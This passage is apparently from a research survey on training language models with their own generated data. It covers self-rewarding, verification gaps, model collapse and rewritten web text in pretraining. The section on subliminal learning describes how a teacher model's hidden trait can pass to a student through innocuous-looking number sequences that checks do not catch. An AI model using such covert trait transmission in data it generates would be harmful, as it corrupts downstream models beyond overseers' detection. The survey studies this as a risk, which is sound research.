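Open-ended requests, such as essays, have no single correct answer, and majority voting is hard to apply because no two responses are the same. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had trained a separate model on human rankings to score responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model to write and score responses, so that its scoring could also improve during training.

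In "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024), researchers first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to rate an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and rated each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average ratings, then trained the model on these pairs to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The resulting model wrote and rated the data for the next round.

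AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With self-rewarding, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its ratings also improved, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs at the start and 81.7% at the end.

These gains are less secure than those on mathematics tests. The answers grew to more than twice their original length, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers without knowing which model had written them, but they used only 50 prompts. In a separate test scored from 1 to 10, the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.8 to 4.2. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

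*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. It proposes having the model judge each step of a solution, where a mistake may be easier to spot than in the whole solution.

### What people still had to supply

None of the five procedures ran without human data.

| Work | What people supplied for fine-tuning | What the filter relied on |
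|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | 9,741 everyday questions or 7,473 mathematics problems, with answers, and a few worked examples | the known answers |
| Singh and colleagues | 7,500 mathematics problems with answers, or 2,342 programming tasks with tests | the known answers or the tests |
| Huang, Gu and colleagues | questions without answers, and a few worked examples | majority vote |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 tasks with one example each | rules about novelty and form |
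| Yuan and colleagues | 3,200 requests with answers, and human rankings used to select 1,630 examples of rating | the model's own ratings |

The table leaves out human work that contributed indirectly, through other models. In the main self-rewarding experiment, Llama 2-Chat, a separate model that Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Yuan and colleagues found that the model in training could write them instead. All the procedures also depended on pretraining text, most of it written by people.

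### How a filter adds information

If a model answers 30% of questions correctly and trains on all its answers, 30% of its training data is correct, and there is no reason to expect its accuracy to improve. A filter that rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones raises that percentage.

Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The filtered data then contains 285 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, so the model trains on data that is about 80% correct, compared with 30% before filtering.

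On harder questions, where only 5% of the answers are right, the same verifier passes 47.5 right answers and 95 wrong ones for every 1,000. Only about 33% of the kept data is right. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the verifier passes a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the share of right answers after filtering is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

If a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 30% of the time, about 80% of the kept answers are right. On harder questions, where the model is right only 5% of the time, about 33% of the kept answers are right. To raise that to 80%, the verifier could pass no more than 1.25% of wrong answers while still passing 95% of right ones. An imperfect verifier therefore leaves the highest share of wrong answers in the data for the questions the model is worst at, which is also where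 the developer most needs new data.

Harder questions also take more compute. The model has to generate roughly 21 answers to get one correct answer that passes the filter, compared with 3.5 for the easier questions. At 2N operations per token, generating 21 answers takes seven times as much compute as training on one.

Checking answers against an answer key doesn't fully verify the reasoning behind them. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a model that reasons badly and picks at random will be right 20% of the time. If 30% of a model's reasoning is sound and always leads to the right answer, and the rest leads to random guesses, only 68% of the reasoning kept for its correct answers will be sound. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, would give their method even more trouble.

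### Measuring the gap between checking and producing

With an answer key or a unit test, the extra information comes from outside the model. When the model is its own verifier, the filter helps only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference and called it the generation-verification gap:

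gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy of all the answers.

In the example above, the gap is 50 points for the easier questions and 28 for the harder ones. A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. The relative gap is 72% for the easier questions and 30% for the harder ones.

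They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. The models checked their own answers by labelling them correct or incorrect, scoring them after written reasoning, or comparing them in pairs. The measured gaps were far smaller than those in the example. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single check gained 2.5 points. Requiring each answer to pass a direct label, a label after written reasoning, and a score after written reasoning raised the gain to 3.7 points, because the checks often marked different answers as wrong.

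With the more reliable checks, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining compute. Almost none of the checks helped small models such as Llama 2 7B, even though these models solved some of the problems. This fits UL2's tiny improvement and Zelikman's finding that the much smaller GPT-2 could not get started on addition. A model must be fairly strong before a developer can use its judgement to improve it.

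Song and colleagues also had one model check another's answers. The gap grew with the strength of the model doing the checking but shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A verifier that is good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model must have learned a date to check it, so checking is no easier than answering. Self-generated data is therefore unlikely to supply facts the model lacks.

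Sudoku is the opposite case, because checking a finished grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus, and that these models could not reason well enough to make up for the shortage.

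### Sharpening

A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model cannot create new information about the world by processing its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can still improve without outside help. They argue that training can raise the probability of good answers that the model already contains but rarely produces, a process they call sharpening.

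A model usually writes an answer one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it has ten equally probable ways to continue, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most probable token at each step leads to one of the 6% answers, while writing several answers and comparing their total probabilities can find the 36% one.

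In this account, the model filters answers by the probability it assigns to each whole answer. Calculating that probability is easy once the answer exists, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples does this search once, in advance. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the best answer above one half, choosing the most probable token at each step is guaranteed to find it.

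The number of samples needed depends on a quantity that Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage:

C = the average over questions of 1/p*,

where p* is the probability that the original model gives to its best answer. If p* is one in ten for every question, C is 10, and if it is one in a million, C is a million. They proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

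The "best" answer here means the most probable one, which may be wrong. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers, which was tried in some cases, preserved much of the benefit. Voting is a similar method for finding the most probable final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Both methods draw out abilities the model already has from pretraining, and can also strengthen its mistakes.

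### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters reached this point about equally fast. Part of the improvement in the first round came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the format that the test required, not from better reasoning.

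The answers also became less varied. After more rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to be right in one or a few attempts, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. This is probably because the model's own checks rejected some rare correct answers, which training then made even rarer. Loss of variety is also a main symptom of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on earlier models' output for several generations.

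Huang, Gu and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in PaLM. After fine-tuning, they had to sample with more randomness for voting to work best. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Using that confidence to filter the next round of data would then be less effective.

Checking solutions against an answer key seems to protect against part of this. After fine-tuning, PaLM 2 was more likely to solve a problem at least once, for every number of attempts Singh and colleagues tested. Their filter kept correct solutions however rare they were, and each round restarted from the original model, which limited how far the training could drift.

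Even when solutions were checked against known answers, gains ran out for two other reasons. A problem the model never solves adds nothing to its training data, which is why Zelikman and colleagues introduced hints. And after several rounds on the same problems, the model starts to overfit to them. Singh's models improved steadily on their training problems, but the third round added less than one point on the MATH test. On APPS, which had only a third as many problems, the second round lowered the test score. By then, there was a shortage of new problems whose solutions could be checked reliably, and large-scale reinforcement learning would soon need many more of them.

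## 2023–2026: whether training on model output degrades models

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers became less varied when it trained on its own output for several rounds. Similarly, if each generation of models learns from web pages that earlier models wrote, errors may build up and unusual material may disappear across the web. The best-known warning is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023 and later appeared in Nature. Later researchers agree that model collapse can happen, but disagree about whether real training meets the conditions for it.

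### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The mechanism is easier to see with a normal distribution (the bell curve) than with a language model, because a normal distribution has only a mean and a variance. We can fit one to 100 measurements, draw 100 new values from it, fit a second curve to those values, and repeat. Each curve after the first is fitted only to values drawn from the one before.

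The simplest estimate of the variance averages the squared distances of the values from their own mean. Values always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out too small, on average by one part in n for n values. After k rounds,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance.

With 100 values, the variance shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is down to 0.99^100, or about 37%.

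Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) applied this correction, and the spread tended to zero in all 25 runs they plotted. Chance typically moves the variance estimate up or down by about 14% each round, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the original variance. A typical run therefore ends near 36% of its starting variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

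More data slows the process in proportion. With a million values a round, the same loss would take about a million rounds.

Rare cases disappear much sooner. If a word makes up a millionth of a text, a random sample of a million words will miss it 37% of the time. A model that only counts words would then give the word zero probability, and it could never return. Suresh and colleagues proved limits on how long a word lasts in such a model. A word that occurs ten times in a large collection has a 10% to 26% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while one that occurs a thousand times is almost certain to survive.

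### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov's team looked for the same effect in OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting synthetic collection, which was the same size as the original, and so on for nine generations.

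Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues reported that later generations trained without any of the original articles lost "20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose from 34 to between 54 and 62. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

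The later models increasingly produced text that was very probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the research on model collapse, gives a milder reading of a chart from the 2023 version. By its account, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

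The experiment probably also exaggerates how quickly variety disappears. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so the text already lacked unusual wording before the next model trained on it.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Old web pages remain available when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training each new model only on its predecessor's output with training it on that output plus all the earlier data. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, stood in for human data. Each trained model then generated a dataset of the same size for training the next model.

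The loss rose over the generations for every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the team kept all the earlier stories as well. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because the loss still rose, though more slowly, when the team replaced the originals with an equally large amount of synthetic text. The loss also rose faster when sampling was less random, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

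A calculation for the simplest case, estimating an average, explains the result. Let v be the expected squared error of an estimate from the original data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds a fresh error of v, and the total after n generations is n × v. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its random error moves the estimate only 1/i as far and adds v/i². The total is

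v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error is similarly bounded in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10v | 100v | none |
| Synthetic only, growing by one batch each time | 2.9v | 5.2v | none |
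| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55v | 1.63v | 1.64v |

In this calculation, the original data alone gives an error of v, and adding synthetic data keeps the error bounded but never brings it below v. By the hundredth generation, the developer is processing a hundred times as much data, and so using more compute, to get a slightly worse estimate. Training each model on a random sample of everything accumulated so far takes less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which the loss seemed to stabilise under this approach, but nobody had proved that it must.

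Even with accumulation, the error of a model that generated pictures of faces rose slowly in the experiments, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

According to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, physicist Matteo Marsili and colleagues have since shown that a single new data point from outside can prevent complete collapse in some simple statistical models. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents this as a possible way around the problem for AI systems. But the result shows only that a fitted distribution keeps some variety, which is a much weaker requirement than staying accurate, and ICTP notes that the models differ from realistic neural networks.

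### When one per cent is too much

A more pessimistic result came from researchers at Meta and New York University. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows, if a fixed share of that set is synthetic. For linear regression with far more examples than inputs, they derived

error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c².

Here d is the number of inputs, n the total number of examples, σ² the random noise in the answers, and p the synthetic share. The quantity c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers is from the true one. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

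Suppose d is 100, σ² is 1, and c² is 1, a value that represents very poor synthetic data. With a million examples, the first term is 0.0001. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the second term is also 0.0001, so the error is twice what it would be with human data alone. With 100 million examples, the first term falls to 0.000001 but the second stays at 0.0001, so the error is about 100 times what it would be with human data alone.

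This result is compatible with the previous one because the two calculations treat errors differently. In Gerstgrasser's calculation, each generation makes new random errors, which partly cancel out in a large collection. All the synthetic examples in Dohmatob's calculation share the same mistake, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce it.

The formula also shows that imperfect synthetic data can reduce error, but that it has to be better the more human data a developer already has. A developer with 10,000 human examples and the same d and σ² has an error of 0.01. Adding 10,000 synthetic examples changes the error to 0.005 + 0.25 × c², which is an improvement if c² is below 0.02. With 100,000 human examples and as many synthetic ones, c² would have to be below 0.002.

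Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and imitations of them written by a 124-million-parameter model. With a moderate share of imitations in the mixture, the models improved more slowly as they trained on more tokens. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but these experiments showed only a slowdown.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same researchers, argues that selecting synthetic examples with a verifier can prevent collapse, for the same reason that filtering helps in fine-tuning. In terms of the formula, a good verifier lowers c², but one that makes the same mistakes as the model would leave c² almost unchanged.

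*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical guarantee against collapse when a model filters its output by its own confidence, with no outside check. Confidence is a useful filter only where it tracks accuracy.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require error on real data to jump, to rise at all, or to grow without limit. Others concern the variety of the output, such as losing rare cases, blurring distinct kinds of data together, or producing things absent from the real data. Another is that additional data helps less than it should.

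Two teams can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results. In a 2023 experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

*Position* argues that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely when synthetic text accumulates alongside human text. It predicts that models will lose rare material but cannot estimate how much. Two of its authors, including Schaeffer, had also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that work.

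They also argue that total collapse would be slow. In the word-counting model, the number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the size of the data set multiplied by a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But by Suresh's calculation, a word that occurs ten times will probably disappear within 100 generations, however large the data set is. An obscure fact that appears on only a few pages faces a similar risk.

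### Ignoring the tokens a model already expects

Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a 2026 study in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence that proposes changing the training procedure instead of the data. The preprint *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes the same method, called truncated cross-entropy. Models tend to generate tokens they assign a high probability, so synthetic text contains many tokens that are easy for the next model to predict. The method leaves a token out of the loss when the model in training already gives it a probability above a threshold, 0.9 in the main tests, so that training concentrates on less predictable tokens.

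Fu's filter does the opposite of truncated cross-entropy by keeping the output a model is most confident about. This may remove mistakes, but it also favours common text. Truncated cross-entropy protects unusual text but doesn't check whether it is true.

Truncated cross-entropy was widely reported to let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The figure compares how much retraining on its own output a model could take before its score on questions about the training text fell below 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Models fell below 75% between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with truncated cross-entropy. The figure therefore measures how long collapse was delayed. It doesn't support the suggestion in Parker's account that a model can handle a 2.3 times larger share of synthetic text. The preprint's conclusion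 gives the factor as 1.7.

Other results in the preprint suggest a more modest benefit. After five rounds of accumulating synthetic data, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama averaged 59.4% on three tests without truncated cross-entropy and 61.1% with it. But when trained only on the original text, the two models had scored 65.9% and 67.8%, so each lost between six and seven points. On these tests, truncated cross-entropy improved the model from the start but did not slow its decline.

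### Traits hidden in harmless data

Generated data can also pass on traits that no filter would detect. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiments. In one, they told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and wrote enthusiastically about cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

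Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. They attribute this to two copies of one model storing things in the same way. A small adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's therefore moves its parameters in general towards the teacher's, including those behind the trait. Training a different model on the same numbers would adjust its parameters in unrelated ways.

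Because the teacher and student must share a base model, this is mainly a risk of self-generated data. NVIDIA met this condition by training specialised versions of its own model as teachers, whereas a company that distils a competitor's model usually starts from a different base. Checking the answers does not prevent the problem, since the numbers can be valid and still carry the trait.

It is uncertain how far subliminal learning extends to ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to developers who train all of a model's parameters. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

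### What each result assumes about real training

In Shumailov's experiment, models collapsed severely only when each generation discarded the human data and trained on model output without selection. Large developers keep their old data and filter what they add. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM (2025) that collapse was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage described. He still advised companies to avoid training on their own models' output. This advice is stricter than the evidence requires, since Singh and colleagues improved a model by training it on its own solutions after checking them against an answer key.

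Shumailov and colleagues also expected developers who had collected web text before chatbots became common to have an advantage. This advantage is small for old text, because anyone can download Common Crawl's archives. It is larger for text about recent events and for records of how people use AI systems, which the companies that run those systems keep private.

Gerstgrasser's reassuring conclusion depends on human text staying in the training set and on the models' errors being mostly random. Human text does stay, but it is doubtful that the errors are mostly random. Chatbots from different companies learn from much the same web pages, and some learn from each other's output, so the same misconception or overused phrase may appear in all of them. Dohmatob's formula is a better guide to these shared errors.

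The formula, however, describes unchecked synthetic data and compares it with the same amount of human data. A developer that has run out of human text can't use more of it instead, and whether generated text is then its best option depends on how that text is made.

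## 2023–2026: rewritten and generated text in pretraining

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, so a few thousand good examples cannot make up for a shortage of human text. Developers first tried having models write textbooks from scratch. From 2024, many switched to having models rewrite web pages, which costs less and usually works better.

### Textbooks written by a model

Microsoft started with computer code. Many files in public code collections only set options or depend on other files, and few explain the algorithms they contain. For *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. They added 6 billion tokens of public code that a filter had rated educational, and trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, for about eight passes over the combined data. They then fine-tuned it on 180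 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, a public model with 12 times as many parameters, solved 33.6% after training on a trillion tokens. The textbooks themselves explain only a little of this. In a smaller model, filtering the public code raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. phi-1 solved only 29% before it trained on the exercises, which have the same form as HumanEval's problems. Microsoft removed exercises that resembled test problems too closely, but some of the gain probably still came from practising the format.

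GPT-3.5 also tended to write similar textbooks. To get more variety, Gunasekar and colleagues gave it a different topic and audience for each textbook and a different function name for each exercise. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a successor for general language. The model could follow simple instructions without being fine-tuned to do so, which Microsoft tentatively attributed to the exercises and answers in the textbooks it was trained on.

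*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger effort. phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of them, with a set of about 290 billion tokens repeated nearly 14 times, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. To produce most of the synthetic text, a model turned passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. Where possible, Microsoft checked the results by running the code or taking a majority vote over several answers.

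phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher, by 56.1% to 50.6% on graduate-level science questions and by 80.4% to 74.6% on competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o 39.4%. Some of that difference may come from later training that discouraged phi-4 from guessing, but another experiment also points to missing facts. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. Compared with the earlier phi-3-medium, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on trivia questions. Making half of the training text rewritten web pages reduced the trivia deficit to 7.7 points. Microsoft therefore kept ordinary web pages in phi-4's training data.

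### Rewriting pages that people wrote

Rewriting a page takes less knowledge than writing a good textbook, because the model mostly needs to understand the text it is given, so a smaller and cheaper model will do. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a public 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite pages from the C4 web collection in four styles: very simple English, English like Wikipedia's, terse scholarly prose, and questions with answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often dropped information from longer ones. They then trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that the models would still learn to handle the typos and poor grammar of the real web.

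This method reached the same performance as ordinary training about three times faster. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on twice as much original text. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from two tests, one of yes-or-no questions and one of common misconceptions.

NVIDIA applied the method to far more text in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a public data set made from Common Crawl. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), NVIDIA researcher Tramel says the data set contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a model with 12 billion parameters wrote 1.9 trillion. NVIDIA used different rewriting prompts for source pages of different quality.

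DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared its own rewriting method with earlier ones in *BeyondWeb* (2025). The company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests. In the three rival mixtures, synthetic text made up 40% of the tokens and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection.

| Synthetic text | Written by | Average score |
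|---|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | people | 56.6% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites, after Maini and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia, a public imitation of phi's textbooks | Mixtral 8x7B | 58.6% |
| Best part of *Nemotron-CC* | a 12-billion-parameter model | 61.1% |
| *BeyondWeb* | a model with about 8 billion parameters | 63.7% |

The model trained on DatologyAI's data needed 23 billion tokens to match the score that a model trained on RedPajama reached after 180 billion. DatologyAI advertises this as a 7.7-fold speed-up, but some of the difference comes from better source pages, because DatologyAI rewrote carefully chosen pages from a different collection.

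In a smaller experiment, DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, half of them from the same set of good web pages. Repeating those pages for the other half gave an average test score of 45.5%. Using new pages instead gave 46.2%, summaries of the original pages gave 46.7%, and fuller rewrites gave 49.2%. Both kinds of rewriting helped more than an equal amount of new human text. One likely reason is that rewriting turned some of the text into a form closer to the tests, which consist of questions. Less than 3% of web text is conversational.

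### How much synthetic text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, avoided that problem by measuring loss on ordinary text from many subjects. They trained over a thousand models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to generate three kinds of synthetic text: polished rewrites of web pages, question-and-answer rewrites, and new textbooks on topics drawn from web pages.

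Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the original web, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of polished rewrites settled at about 30% for every model size they tried. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% to 30% as models and data sets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller experiments.

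In these experiments, rewritten text did not cause the slowdown that theories of model collapse predict, though generated textbooks sometimes did. But Kang and colleagues used unfiltered Common Crawl as their human text, and part of the large speed-up probably came from the rewriter cleaning up bad pages. A developer that already filters its pages well should expect a smaller speed-up. The fitted curves suggest that larger models benefit less from a high share of synthetic text.

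Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, asked how far performance can rise as developers generate more training data. Their system, SynthLLM, selects mathematical web pages, extracts the main concepts, and combines concepts from different pages into new questions, which public models then answer. The team, mostly at Microsoft, continued training three Llama models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of these questions and answers. Accuracy on competition mathematics reached 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

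The results followed the rectified law for fine-tuning, which allows for what a model already knows. Extending the curves, the team predicted that improvement would slow after about 300 billion synthetic tokens, nearly 70 times as many as it had tried. By the same curves, the smaller model would reach 83.1% after a trillion tokens and the larger one 82.6%. It seems unlikely that the smaller of two similar models would end up ahead, so the 300-billion-token forecast deserves little weight. The experiment also continued the training of finished models, so its results may not apply to pretraining from scratch.

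### Does the gain come from a stronger generator?

In all these experiments, the generator had been trained on far more text than the new model. Rewriting might therefore be a form of distillation, which would be of little use to the developer of the strongest model.

Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better rewrites for training than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and its polished rewrites were worse. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. If the main benefit were distillation, in which the generator's knowledge passes to the new model, larger generators should produce better training text. These results count against that explanation but don't rule it out, because even a small generator may have been trained on trillions of tokens.

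In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite a small collection of documents many times, then continued training the same model on the rewrites. Its accuracy on questions about long reading passages improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the original passages. On anatomy questions, training on rewritten textbooks improved accuracy by only 3.0%, while letting the model look up passages in the textbooks as it answered improved accuracy by 12.6%. The textbooks therefore contained much that the model had not learned from the rewrites.

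Kotha and colleagues also trained the generator on the documents before it rewrote them, but this did not make its rewrites more useful. If a better generator doesn't produce better rewrites, a developer gains little by repeating the process with each improved model.

In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, no outside model wrote any of the text. The method, developed at Apple and Stanford, has three steps:

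1. A search finds pairs of documents on related subjects within the pretraining collection, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. The developer takes a model pretrained on that collection and trains it to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. The model writes new documents from those in the collection, and a fresh model trains on the old and new documents together.

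Yang and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters. They compared their method with repeating the same real text 20 times, and with training on much more real text. They used the same total number of training tokens in all three cases.

| Distinct real text available | Total training tokens | Average score with repetition only | With generated documents | With much more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
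| 10 billion tokens | 200 billion | 49.5% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| 50 billion tokens | 1 trillion | 56.6% | 57.3% | 58.1% |

The generated documents gave 42% of the benefit of extra real text in the smaller experiment and 49% in the larger one. The 49% is a ratio of two small gains, 0.7 points from generated documents and 1.5 points from real text. The real text in the larger experiment also contained only 482 billion distinct tokens, used about twice, because the team did not have a trillion distinct tokens. On two measures of text prediction, the generated documents gave about half the benefit of more real text in the smaller experiment, but only about a sixth in the larger one.

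Some of the improvement may come from less repetition, since the generated documents replaced some passes over the real text. In the smaller experiment, the model trained on the real text 12.5 times instead of 20. Even so, the generated text was more useful than the extra passes it replaced, and the model that wrote it had no stronger teacher.

### A scaling law for rewriting

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out how much text a developer should rewrite when it has to pay for the rewriting. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

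L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

N and D are as before. R is now the fraction of training tokens that a model has rewritten, and T is the number of distinct tokens of ordinary text available.

The constant E of the Chinchilla formula becomes a function of R, because the mixture affects the lowest loss a model can reach:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

The five constants come from experiments. The first logarithm adds a loss that grows as rewrites displace ordinary text. The second adds a loss that is largest when there are no rewrites and disappears when R is 1. λₙ and λₛ set the sizes of these losses, and ρₙ and ρₛ can be read as measures of how well each kind of text substitutes for the other. If ρₙ and ρₛ are both close to zero, neither kind can replace the other, and E(R) is lowest when R is about λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ). If λₙ is also twice as large as λₛ, the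 best share of rewrites is about one third, close to what Kang and colleagues found.

The last term is a penalty for repeating ordinary text, adapted from the work of Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1).

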